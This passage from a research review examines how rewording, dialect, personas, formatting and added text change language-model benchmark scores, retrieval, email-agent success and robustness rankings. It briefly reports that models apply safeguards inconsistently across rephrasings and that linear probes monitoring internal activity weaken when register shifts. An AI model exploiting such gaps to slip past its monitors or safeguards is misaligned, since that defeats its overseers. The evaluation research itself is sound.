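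The same rewriter also produced a version in plain Standard American English, which serves as a control because any general damage from machine rewriting should affect both versions.

Scores varied considerably between personas. On common-sense questions, Qwen-3-32B's accuracy was 78 per cent with the best-scoring personas and 73 per cent with the worst. On programming problems, it was 18 and 12 per cent. Truong and colleagues report average gaps of 11 and 28 percentage points on these two tests across ten models, but these are probably relative changes, since a model that scores 18 per cent cannot lose 28 points.

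The researchers picked the best and worst personas after seeing the scores, so some gap between them was bound to appear. But chance is a poor explanation for how often the same personas did badly. Fourteen of them fell in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three tests. Nine of the 14 had less than a high-school education, and four were elderly.

The rewriter invented how elderly people write, so this result does not show that models serve real elderly people badly. Truong and colleagues warn against reading the personas as portraits of real groups. All ten models also received the same rewrites, so one clumsy rewrite could lower all their scores. The worst-scoring personas used simpler sentences and more hedges. A passage that says "I think it was maybe Tuesday" still contains the answer, but the hedging makes it look less reliable.

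The models did not always find the same writing styles difficult. Across the 14 personas, the correlation between models' scores was 0.84 for questions about a conversation, 0.44 for programming and 0.07 for common-sense questions. On the common-sense questions, a style that was hard for one model was hardly any more likely to be hard for another.

The models' rankings barely changed. But in a simulation based on a public leaderboard for the programming test, a model could fall 19 places or rise 14 depending on the mix of personas. The simulation changed one model's score and kept the others fixed. If models tend to struggle with the same personas on this test, as the correlation of 0.44 implies, the real changes would be smaller.

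### The tone of the instruction

In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) changed only the instruction before each test question, phrasing it as a command ("Solve the problem step by step"), a question, a statement or an exclamation ("How important it is to solve the problem step by step!"). They gave ten models four maths and science tests.

The largest shift was 16.7 percentage points, for Qwen 2.5-72B on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. That is a difference of five problems. The model also chose its words partly at random. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem, the best and worst of four runs with identical instructions would typically differ by four or five problems. The difference would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and never solved others, which is likely. Chance could still account for much of the largest shift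 among ten models.

When the models always chose the most probable word, the shift for Qwen 2.5-72B shrank to 6.7 points, or two problems, which is too few to show which tone works best.

Jang and colleagues also measured how similar a model's four responses to a problem were in grammar, vocabulary and organisation, whereas consistency, as defined earlier, compares only the final answers. Across 40 combinations of model and test, similarity had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy when models chose the most probable word. They suggest using similarity as a sign of reliability. But the 40 combinations mix easy and hard tests, which could produce the correlation even if similarity did not indicate which model is better. Easy problems raise accuracy, and they may raise similarity too. Gemma 3-27B, for example, wrote much more similar responses to school maths problems than to competition problems.

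### Finding a document before answering

Many assistants first search a collection of documents and then pass the best matches to a language model, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Unusual wording in a query can make the search fail before the model receives any text.

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested this with two search models, nine language models and four sets of questions. They used GPT-4o mini to make the questions less formal, less readable or more polite, and created errors by adding typos or machine-translating the questions into Afrikaans and back. For questions that people had typed into Bing, the table shows how much worse the search became at finding the answer in its top five documents. The last column gives the average change in length across all four sets.

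| Change | Relative drop, Contriever (per cent) | Relative drop, ModernBERT (per cent) | Added length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less formal | 40.4 | 15.6 | 13.7 |
| Less readable | 21.1 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| More polite | 16.4 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Translated and back | 9.1 | 17.5 | −0.3 |

The 40 per cent is relative to an original score of only 0.25, so it is a loss of about 10 points.

Informality may not be the main cause of that loss, because the casual rewrites also made questions longer. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!", which is nearly twice as long and adds nothing about the book. Length doesn't fully explain the loss either, since polite questions gained more words than unreadable ones and lost less. Testing formality fairly would still require casual questions as short as the originals.

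The effect of grammar is also doubtful. Averaged over all the questions, round-trip translation caused the largest relative drop, 19.6 per cent, followed by typos at 18.5 per cent. But in the example that Cao and colleagues give, the translation also changed the name of a ship from HMS Blankney to "HMS Blankey", so the search may have failed because of the misspelt name rather than the new grammar.

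Retrieval made the whole system more sensitive to wording. On one set of questions about people, places and things, changes in wording lowered performance by 22.5 per cent with retrieval and by 10.8 per cent when the language models answered from memory.

Final-answer scores fell by an average of 41 per cent when an answer had to match the reference exactly, but by 16.5 per cent when it only had to contain the reference. Much of the larger drop probably reflects correct answers written differently from the reference, as with "50 years" and "Fifty years" in tests of reworded instructions.

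### Asking an email assistant to do something

An assistant that can send or delete emails has more ways to fail than one that only answers questions. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to such assistants along five scales: direct to indirect, formal to casual, concise to verbose, calm to emotional, and grammatical to ungrammatical. They also applied the Multi-VALUE rules for four English dialects at full strength, making the dialect versions a deliberate worst case.

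A program checked that numbers, names and addresses had survived, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each rewrite still asked for the same thing. The researchers then used three tests:

- EnronQA has questions about a person's inbox. A search picks five emails, and the model answers from them. The researchers used 400 questions.
- ToolTalk has conversations in which an agent must take a series of actions with software tools. They used 50 of these.
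- WorkBench has tasks in a simulated office, and a task counts as done only if everything ends up in the right state. They used the 90 email tasks.

The table gives the drops for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, the main model in the study. An asterisk marks a drop significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Version | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score (per cent) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
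| Indirect | 3.2* | 22.4* | 10.7* |
| Formal | 1.0 | 13.9* | 12.2* |
| Casual | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Verbose | 3.0* | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Emotional | −0.5 | 8.7 | 8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | 1.8 | 9.3* | 4.1 |
| Indian English | 3.9* | 14.7* | 1.9 |
| Singapore English | 2.6* | 8.7* | 7.0* |
| Black South African English | 2.7* | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Nigerian English | 2.7* | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The researchers made 42 comparisons, with four plain rewrites as controls, and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so about two would look significant by chance. One of the controls, making requests more concise, also lowered ToolTalk scores by 9.0 points, so the smaller drops on that test deserve some caution. The drops for indirect and formal requests on ToolTalk are too large for either problem to explain.

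The EnronQA experiments compared three search methods and recorded whether the right email was among the five returned. BM25, the oldest, ranks emails by the words they share with the question. With BM25, verbose questions lowered accuracy by 26 points because the extra words pushed the right email out of the top five. SPLADE, which learns how much each word should count, found the right email almost as often as before, and accuracy fell by only 3 points. A better search method would therefore fix most of this problem.

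On indirect questions, GPT-5.6-terra with SPLADE search got 13 fewer answers right out of 400, and the search missed 7 more emails. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss arises after the search, but up to about half of it could come from the missing emails. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger for dialect, where accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points and the search's success rate fell by only 0.9 points.

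The agents mostly failed by leaving work undone. On ToolTalk, the share of required actions that the agent carried out fell by 11 percentage points for indirect requests and 10 for formal ones, with no significant change in wrong actions. On WorkBench, formal requests raised the share of tasks in which the agent did nothing from 0.4 to 12.2 per cent, while the share with unwanted changes fell from 8.9 to 4.8 per cent. A user might not notice skipped work for days, since the agent can still reply politely.

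The position of the verb that names the requested action may explain part of this. "Forward Anna's invoice to Sam" starts with that verb. "I would be grateful if you could forward Anna's invoice to Sam" puts it in a subordinate clause, and "Sam still hasn't got Anna's invoice" leaves it out. A careful human assistant might respond to the last version by asking whether to forward the invoice, so failing to act on a hint is not always a mistake.

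Some hints may also have left out too much. On WorkBench, 26 of the 90 indirect rewrites failed the checks, mostly because they no longer made clear what to change. The published results still count all 90 tasks, and it is unclear how the researchers handled the 26 that failed. Faulty rewrites could therefore explain the whole 10.7-point drop on WorkBench, which is about 10 tasks.

**The best-scoring model was not the most robust to changes in style.** GPT-5.6-terra had the highest original scores on both tests that Chen and colleagues ran with three models. But its scores also dropped significantly most often, in 11 of 20 comparisons, against 8 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1 for Kimi-K2.6.

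Counting significant drops is a crude way to compare models. On indirect ToolTalk requests, GPT-5.6-terra lost the most points (22.4, against 19.7 for GPT-5.4-mini and 14.3 for Kimi), but GPT-5.4-mini kept the smallest share of its original score (47%, against 57% for GPT-5.6-terra and 64% for Kimi). Kimi did best on both measures. Individual results can also be erratic with only 50 conversations. On ToolTalk requests in Black South African English, GPT-5.4-mini lost 18 points and GPT-5.6-terra lost none.

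The finding that casual requests do little harm differs from that of Cao and colleagues, whose less formal questions were much harder to search with. This may be partly because their rewriter added greetings and asides, while the casual emails mainly had contractions, shorthand and loose punctuation. The search method matters too. When Chen and colleagues used BGE-M3, which compares texts by overall meaning as Cao and colleagues' search models do, casual questions lowered accuracy by about 3 points for all three language models.

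### Bias scores and signals inside a model

Style can also distort measurements other than accuracy. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, rewrote CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ only in the social group they mention. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model should score 50 per cent. Three people checked the informal rewrites, and all three had to agree that the meaning was the same.

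Informal wording reduced the measured bias, by up to 8.33 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to one demeaning claim when it was about Latinos than when it was about Asians, but adding the neutral opening "It's important to acknowledge that:" reversed this.

Scores for bias about appearance, sexual orientation and religion were the least stable, varying by more than 20 per cent. These are also some of the smaller categories. Only 63 pairs concern appearance, so a few changed preferences can alter that score considerably.

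A lower score for informal text does not mean the model would treat people more fairly. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) similarly reports that slang, emoji and references to events changed how models rated biased statements. The models may have classified the casual versions as opinion or treated the source as less credible, but the experiment could not separate these explanations. Truong and colleagues also cite evidence that models apply their safeguards inconsistently when people phrase the same content differently.

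Register can also affect tools that monitor a model's internal activity. One such tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to predict, for example, whether a medical statement is true. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on textbook language and tested them on the same facts in three other registers: a patient's plain wording, a doctor's abbreviated notes, and internet slang.

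They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Changing the register lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average, with the largest drop on doctors' notes. Moving to other medical specialties lowered it by only 0.03, but moving to two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21.

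Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes are largely robust to register, but this may be slightly overstated. They tried probes at many layers of each model and reported the best layer for each register, which they chose using the same statements they scored it on. A hospital would have to pick one layer in advance, so the loss could be larger.

### Whether it is still the same request

All these comparisons assume that a rewrite keeps the original request. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) checked this on a large scale while producing training data. They used language models to rewrite the user's side of existing chats in the style of invented people, which gave about 1.24 million conversations.

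A judge model first asked whether each rewritten message kept the user's intent, and 96.6 per cent passed. The researchers then had the judge apply stricter labels:

| Strict label | Share of messages (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Same request | 74.0 |
| Added content | 18.5 |
| Dropped content | 4.1 |
| Changed scope | 3.5 |

The first check had let through 91.5 per cent of the messages that the strict check flagged. In one of them, the original user wanted examples of situations that call for quick decisions, but the version rewritten in the voice of an asylum policy adviser asked for examples about asylum cases.

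People also disagree somewhat about whether a request has changed. Two of the researchers labelled 100 messages without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.60 on whether the request was the same. The judge's kappa was 0.60 with one researcher and 0.41 with the other, and a second judge model had a kappa of 0.63 with the first judge. Both researchers disagreed with the judge in nine cases, and the judge was stricter in eight of them. The true share of altered requests is therefore probably somewhat below 26 per cent. Both researchers thought the core request had survived in 92 of the 100 messages.

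The amount of drift depends on the rewriting model. In a smaller test, even without a persona, Ministral-3-14B added content to 8.9 per cent of messages, while Gemma-4-31B added content to none. The personas also made some habits more common than they are among real users. After rewriting, 43 per cent of messages from synthetic chats began in lower case, compared with 27 per cent of real users' messages.

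These rates do not transfer directly to the style tests, because most of those tests discarded rewrites that failed a check. Some checks were stricter than others. Truong and colleagues required only that the passage still support the answer, so a rewrite with distracting additions could pass. Cao and colleagues checked by hand and found that about 5 per cent of their rewritten questions no longer had the same answer. If retrieval failed on all of those questions, they would account for about a third of the average 15 per cent drop in retrieval, and for most of the 6.5 per cent drop that Cao and colleagues attribute to politeness.

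## Separating sensitivity to wording from difficulty of the task

A model may get a reworded question wrong because of the new wording, or because it could not reliably answer the question in any wording. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues try to separate these causes by asking each question in many versions and splitting the variation in the results into variation between questions and variation between versions of the same question.

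### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model answers four items in four wordings each, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

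Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance of the four shares (1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0) is 0.15625. This part reflects difficulty, since the model always gets item A right and item D wrong. Within an item, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share right, and it averages 0.09375 over the four items. The two parts add up to the total:

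$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.15625}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{0.09375}_{\text{within items}}$$

Dividing the part within items by the total gives 37.5 per cent, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score. Accuracy alone would not reveal this sensitivity, because the model scores 50 per cent in every wording. Switching to wording 2, for example, makes it get item B wrong but item C right.

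A model can have a high brittleness score and still make few mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 items in ten wordings each and makes ten mistakes, each on a different item. It is 99 per cent accurate, but its brittleness score is 91 per cent because the items are almost equally difficult. The score also depends on which changes the testers choose. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher changes would raise it, so it is only useful for comparing models on the same changes.

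### Chance in a single run

The model in the example got item B wrong only in wording 2. That wording may have misled it, or the model may have had a 75 per cent chance of answering item B correctly in any wording and happened to fail on that attempt. Running every wording several times, as Faghih and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

Romanou and colleagues derive a version of their formula with a third part for chance, but they could not estimate it because they ran each wording only once. Any effect of chance is therefore included in the part they attribute to wording, so they describe that part as an upper limit.

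They assume that chance matters little because the models ran with nearly deterministic settings. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next word. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and others in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 9 points.

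Other evidence also suggests that chance variation in answers can be large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied the same kind of split to repeated runs of unchanged questions and found that when two models answer the same questions, chance in their answers usually adds more uncertainty to the comparison than the choice of questions does. For creative writing tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 per cent of the variance to repeated sampling. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B's answers on TruthfulQA disagreed more than a third as often when the wording stayed the same as when it changed, so chance could account for more than a third of the disagreement between wordings.

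Chance affects average accuracy much less than it affects Brittlebench's brittleness scores, because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out over a large test. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports three complete runs with two models at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy differed between runs by much less than it fell when people rewrote the questions. The drops in accuracy that Brittlebench reports are therefore more trustworthy than its brittleness scores.

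### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using 15 kinds of change in four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typing errors, missing small words and words split in two
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt
- added text, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

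The table shows average accuracy on the original questions, then the drop in points from the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Original accuracy (per cent) | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
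| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline result, that performance can fall by up to about 21 per cent, comes from Llama-3.1-8B with quotation marks around the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the quotation marks lowered accuracy from 33.1 to 10.7 per cent, well below guessing. A model that misunderstood the questions should still guess some correctly. The scoring program accepted only an answer letter inside a special marker, so the quotation marks probably often stopped the model from answering in the required form.

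The drops from word-level changes are more consistent across models, at 6 to 10 points. However, the typing errors were frequent, since each word had a 50 per cent chance of getting one. Paraphrase did little harm except to GPT-5, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

On programming problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the broken words into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run. This is a serious failure if users make such errors, but it does not mean the model misunderstood the problems.

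Variation within items accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. For a model that gets about 79 per cent of answers right, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on the original questions, a brittleness score of 25 per cent would mean that two versions of a question give one right and one wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time. That rate is noticeable, but less alarming than "a quarter of the variance" may sound.

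Romanou and colleagues also tested whether reasoning step by step made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust to word-level changes. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points without reasoning, from 92.0 to 89.2 per cent, and by 2.4 points with it, from 93.0 to 90.6. They conclude that reasoning makes the model slightly more robust. But the changes increased errors by about a third in both cases, so the smaller drop may only reflect that the model made fewer errors with reasoning to begin with.

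### Why rankings seem both stable and unstable

A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. This result seems to conflict with the test of 34 models, whose rankings hardly changed when the questions were reworded.

The two results are compatible because they count different things. The 63 per cent includes every case in which any two models swapped places. With 34 models, even a Kendall's tau of 0.9 would mean that about 28 of the 561 pairs (5 per cent) had swapped, and Brittlebench would count that ranking as changed.

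Some of Brittlebench's models also had similar scores. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B were only 1.7 points apart on average, so a small difference in how much their scores dropped could reverse their order.

Romanou and colleagues also report Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree and equal 1 if they are identical. In a ranking of six models, swapping two adjacent models gives a correlation of 0.94. For paraphrases, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 when the prompt contained no solved examples, which corresponds to two or three such swaps. For quotation marks and new lines, it was only 0.63 to 0.67.

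Paraphrase mostly changes the ranking of models whose scores were already close, while odd formatting can change a model's score much more. A benchmark that uses only one wording is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two models a point or two apart.

### Single answers and average scores

Messing's analysis of MMLU seems to contradict Brittlebench even more strongly. Prompt wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance, compared with more than half on the same benchmark in Brittlebench.

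But Messing measured uncertainty in a model's average score, not in its individual answers. In the example with four items, the wording changed some answers but left the average at 50 per cent every time. Similarly, average accuracy in Messing's test ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four versions of the prompt. These versions also changed only the instruction, not the questions, which is a milder change than misspelling half the words.

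About 80 per cent of the uncertainty in the average came from the choice of test questions, so a tester with a limited budget should add questions first. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from Messing's recommended plan. When no more questions were available, using the rest of the budget for new wordings eventually halved the error compared with using one wording. But for a user who asks one question once, the variation in individual answers matters more than the average.

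### Whether robustness comes with mastery

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that better performance also brings greater robustness well before a model is perfect. They argue that robustness depends mainly on how well a model has mastered a task and only weakly on the model itself. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it is likely to improve as models get better at each task.

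Nine open-weight models answered 100 items from each of six datasets, whose tasks range from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each model answered every item in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of solved examples, three random-noise conditions (one without noise) and two temperatures. An item counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times.

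Accuracy explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in consistency across the 54 combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, where the models were 95 to 97 per cent accurate, they were consistent on 81 to 94 per cent of items. Consistency was much lower on the hardest datasets.

Guessing may explain part of this relationship. A model that guesses between four options is right about 25 per cent of the time in any wording, so its answers vary a lot even if wording has no effect on them. Guessing may also explain why Romanou and colleagues found in Brittlebench that variation within items dominated on MMLU and GPQA. They suggested that many models had already reached a similar level on these benchmarks. That could be true of MMLU, but Llama-3.3-70B, which both groups tested, got only 46 per cent of the GPQA questions right in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study.

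**The baseline is too easy to beat.** Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that the high consistency is not just a by-product of high accuracy, because it far exceeds what chance would give. Their baseline assumes that a model has the same probability of being right on every item and that its 24 answers are independent. A model that is 95 per cent accurate should then get all 24 right on only 29 per cent of items:

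$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$$

But some items are harder than others. A model that always gives the same wrong answers to 5 of 100 items is 95 per cent accurate and perfectly consistent. Even a very erratic model can beat the baseline. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and guesses at random on the other 10. It is 95 per cent accurate on average and consistent on about 90 per cent of the questions, which is 61 points above the baseline. On IMDB, the real models beat the baseline by an average of 43 points. Beating the baseline may therefore show only that failures cluster on hard items.

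**Differences between datasets can hide differences between models.** Based on the published scores, differences between datasets account for about 87 per cent of the variance in accuracy across the 54 combinations. A strong overall correlation between accuracy and consistency therefore mostly shows that models are more consistent on easy datasets than on hard ones. It is much weaker evidence of whether two models with the same accuracy are equally robust.

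Models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94 per cent accurate, within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78 per cent of items and the smaller one on 56 per cent. This gap is unlikely to be chance, even with only 100 items, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues picked it out as a notable case.

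ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, measures robustness by how much a model's score on an item varies between versions of the item, so an item that a model always gets wrong counts as fully robust. The published scores for 14 models show quite different patterns on two of its datasets.

| Dataset | Range of model scores (per cent) | Correlation between score and robustness |
|---|---|---|
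| WikiTableQuestions | 62 to 92 | 0.98 |
| FinQA | 4 to 47 | −0.11 |

On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest accuracy, 4 per cent, and the highest robustness, 0.63. Without that model, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is about 0.6, so the two are still related among the other models. But on a hard task, a model can get a high score on this kind of robustness measure by being wrong every time.

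Tasks of equal difficulty, as measured by average accuracy, can also differ in consistency. *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. The models were more consistent on individual questions about small tables than on those about whether an argument was logically valid.

In practice, sensitivity to wording and task difficulty differ in which items fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to deploy safely than one that fails on different tasks each time, because developers can find the fixed failures and route those tasks to a person. Across the 15 models they tested as agents, sensitivity to reworded instructions varied substantially. On GAIA, a benchmark with three levels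 of difficulty, robustness had no systematic relationship with difficulty.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that robustness mainly follows mastery. Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and counted any ratio above 1 as 1, so equal gains and losses from rewording would give a perfect score. They also used only 165 GAIA tasks across three difficulty levels, so a weak relationship would be hard to detect.

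Mastering a task clearly makes a model more consistent, but the evidence does not justify measuring robustness less. A company choosing between two models that are both 94 per cent accurate still needs to know which one changes its answers more often when questions are reworded.

### Changes that averages conceal

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured changes on individual items with a better control for chance. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words in front of each question instead of rewording it. They ran each question 20 times alone and 20 times with added text, using ten different texts. They then estimated how much the results would differ by chance alone and subtracted that from the measured changes.

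The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. "Average size of change" counts gains and losses alike, and the last column gives the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

| Model | Accuracy without text (per cent) | Change in accuracy (points) | Average size of change (points) | Loss on worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
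| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a loss of 15.9 points on a tenth of the questions would by itself have lowered overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, but gains on other questions outweighed this and accuracy rose slightly. Across the study's four benchmarks, the average size of change reached 13.6 points and the loss on the worst tenth of questions reached 53.2.

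The first four models in the table had almost the same accuracy, but the average size of change was more than twice as large for Gemini as for GPT-5.5. This is further evidence that equally accurate models can differ in robustness. All the models in these studies are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the results do not show how often the newest models change their answers.

The questions that changed differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Testers therefore cannot use one model to identify which questions will be fragile for another.

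A model's own uncertainty was a better guide to how much the added text would change its answers. Answers tended to change more on questions that the model got right only some of the time without the text. The correlation was modest, at 0.21, when Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty and change in separate runs. This supports part of the argument about mastery, since a model is less likely to change an answer it is sure of. Uncertainty did not predict whether the text would make a question easier or harder.

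Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4.1 less sensitive to wording on MMLU-Pro. The average size of change fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

Comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, gives the strongest evidence that robustness does not simply follow performance. Google's Gemma-4-12B improved from 58.5 to 78.5 per cent on MMLU, but the loss on its worst tenth of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B also became slightly more accurate and less stable. However, Zhang and colleagues tested these smaller models with a form of likelihood scoring, which can misjudge a model trained to reply in full sentences, so part of the increase in instability may come from the scoring.

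## Whether different tests agree on which models are robust

Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they change their answers when the input is reworded. It is less clear whether the model that changes its answers least under one kind of rewording also does so under others. If it does, one good test could replace the rest.

If robustness is a single property, models should rank in roughly the same order of robustness across different changes to the input, different tasks and repeated tests. This should hold even among models of equal ability. Researchers have to control for ability because a weak model gives more answers with low confidence, so almost any change to the input will alter some of them. Two tests could therefore agree simply because both pick out the weak models.

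If robustness is a single property, different tests should rank models similarly, even if some changes do more harm than others. Typing errors could lower the average model's score by 8 points and paraphrases by only 1, yet both tests could rank the models identically. Much of the evidence against a single property is weaker than it looks because it concerns average harm, which doesn't show whether the rankings agree.

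### Reliability, validity and factors

AI researchers have borrowed terms from psychologists, who have long had to decide whether several tests measure one trait. Reliability is how closely a measurement repeats under the same conditions, usually expressed as a correlation between two sets of results. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes test-retest reliability, checked by running the same prompt again, from parallel-forms reliability, checked with different versions of the prompt. For a test of robustness to paraphrase, a retest would repeat the same questions and paraphrases, and a parallel form would use new paraphrases. If the test is reliable, the same models should score as robust in both cases.

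A test can reliably measure an erratic model's sensitivity, for example if the model's score drops by about 10 points every time someone runs the test.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different properties. A dialect test that ranked models exactly as a maths exam does would lack discriminant validity, because it would probably be measuring maths. A test's name is a poor guide to either kind of validity. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that sets of questions on the same topic sometimes reverse the ranking of models.

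A factor is a hidden variable that would explain why scores on several tests rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest model of this kind. With one factor, it can be written as:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *x* is the robustness of model *i* on test *j*, and *f* is the model's level of the hidden property. The loading *λ* is how strongly the test reflects that property, and *e* is everything else, including chance and weaknesses specific to that test. If the scores are standardized and the *e* terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should have a correlation of 0.48. If every test reflects the same property, all the correlations should be positive.

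### Ranking eight models by four kinds of change

Romanou and colleagues published drops in accuracy for eight models under four kinds of change, but did not calculate whether the same models are robust to all four. The table uses their figures to rank the models under each kind of change, from the smallest drop (1) to the largest (8).

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
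| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings using the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

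For word-level changes and padding, the squared rank differences add up to 60, so with *n* = 8 models the correlation is 1 − 360/504, or 0.29. The same calculation gives the other five correlations.

| | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Padding | | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| Added text | | | −0.45 |

The average is 0.02, so a model's rank on one kind of change hardly helps predict its rank on another. GPT-5 lost the least of any model from padding and the most from paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing from paraphrase but the most from every other change.

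Allowing for ability doesn't reveal any hidden agreement. After adjusting for the models' ranks on the original questions, the average correlation falls to −0.13.

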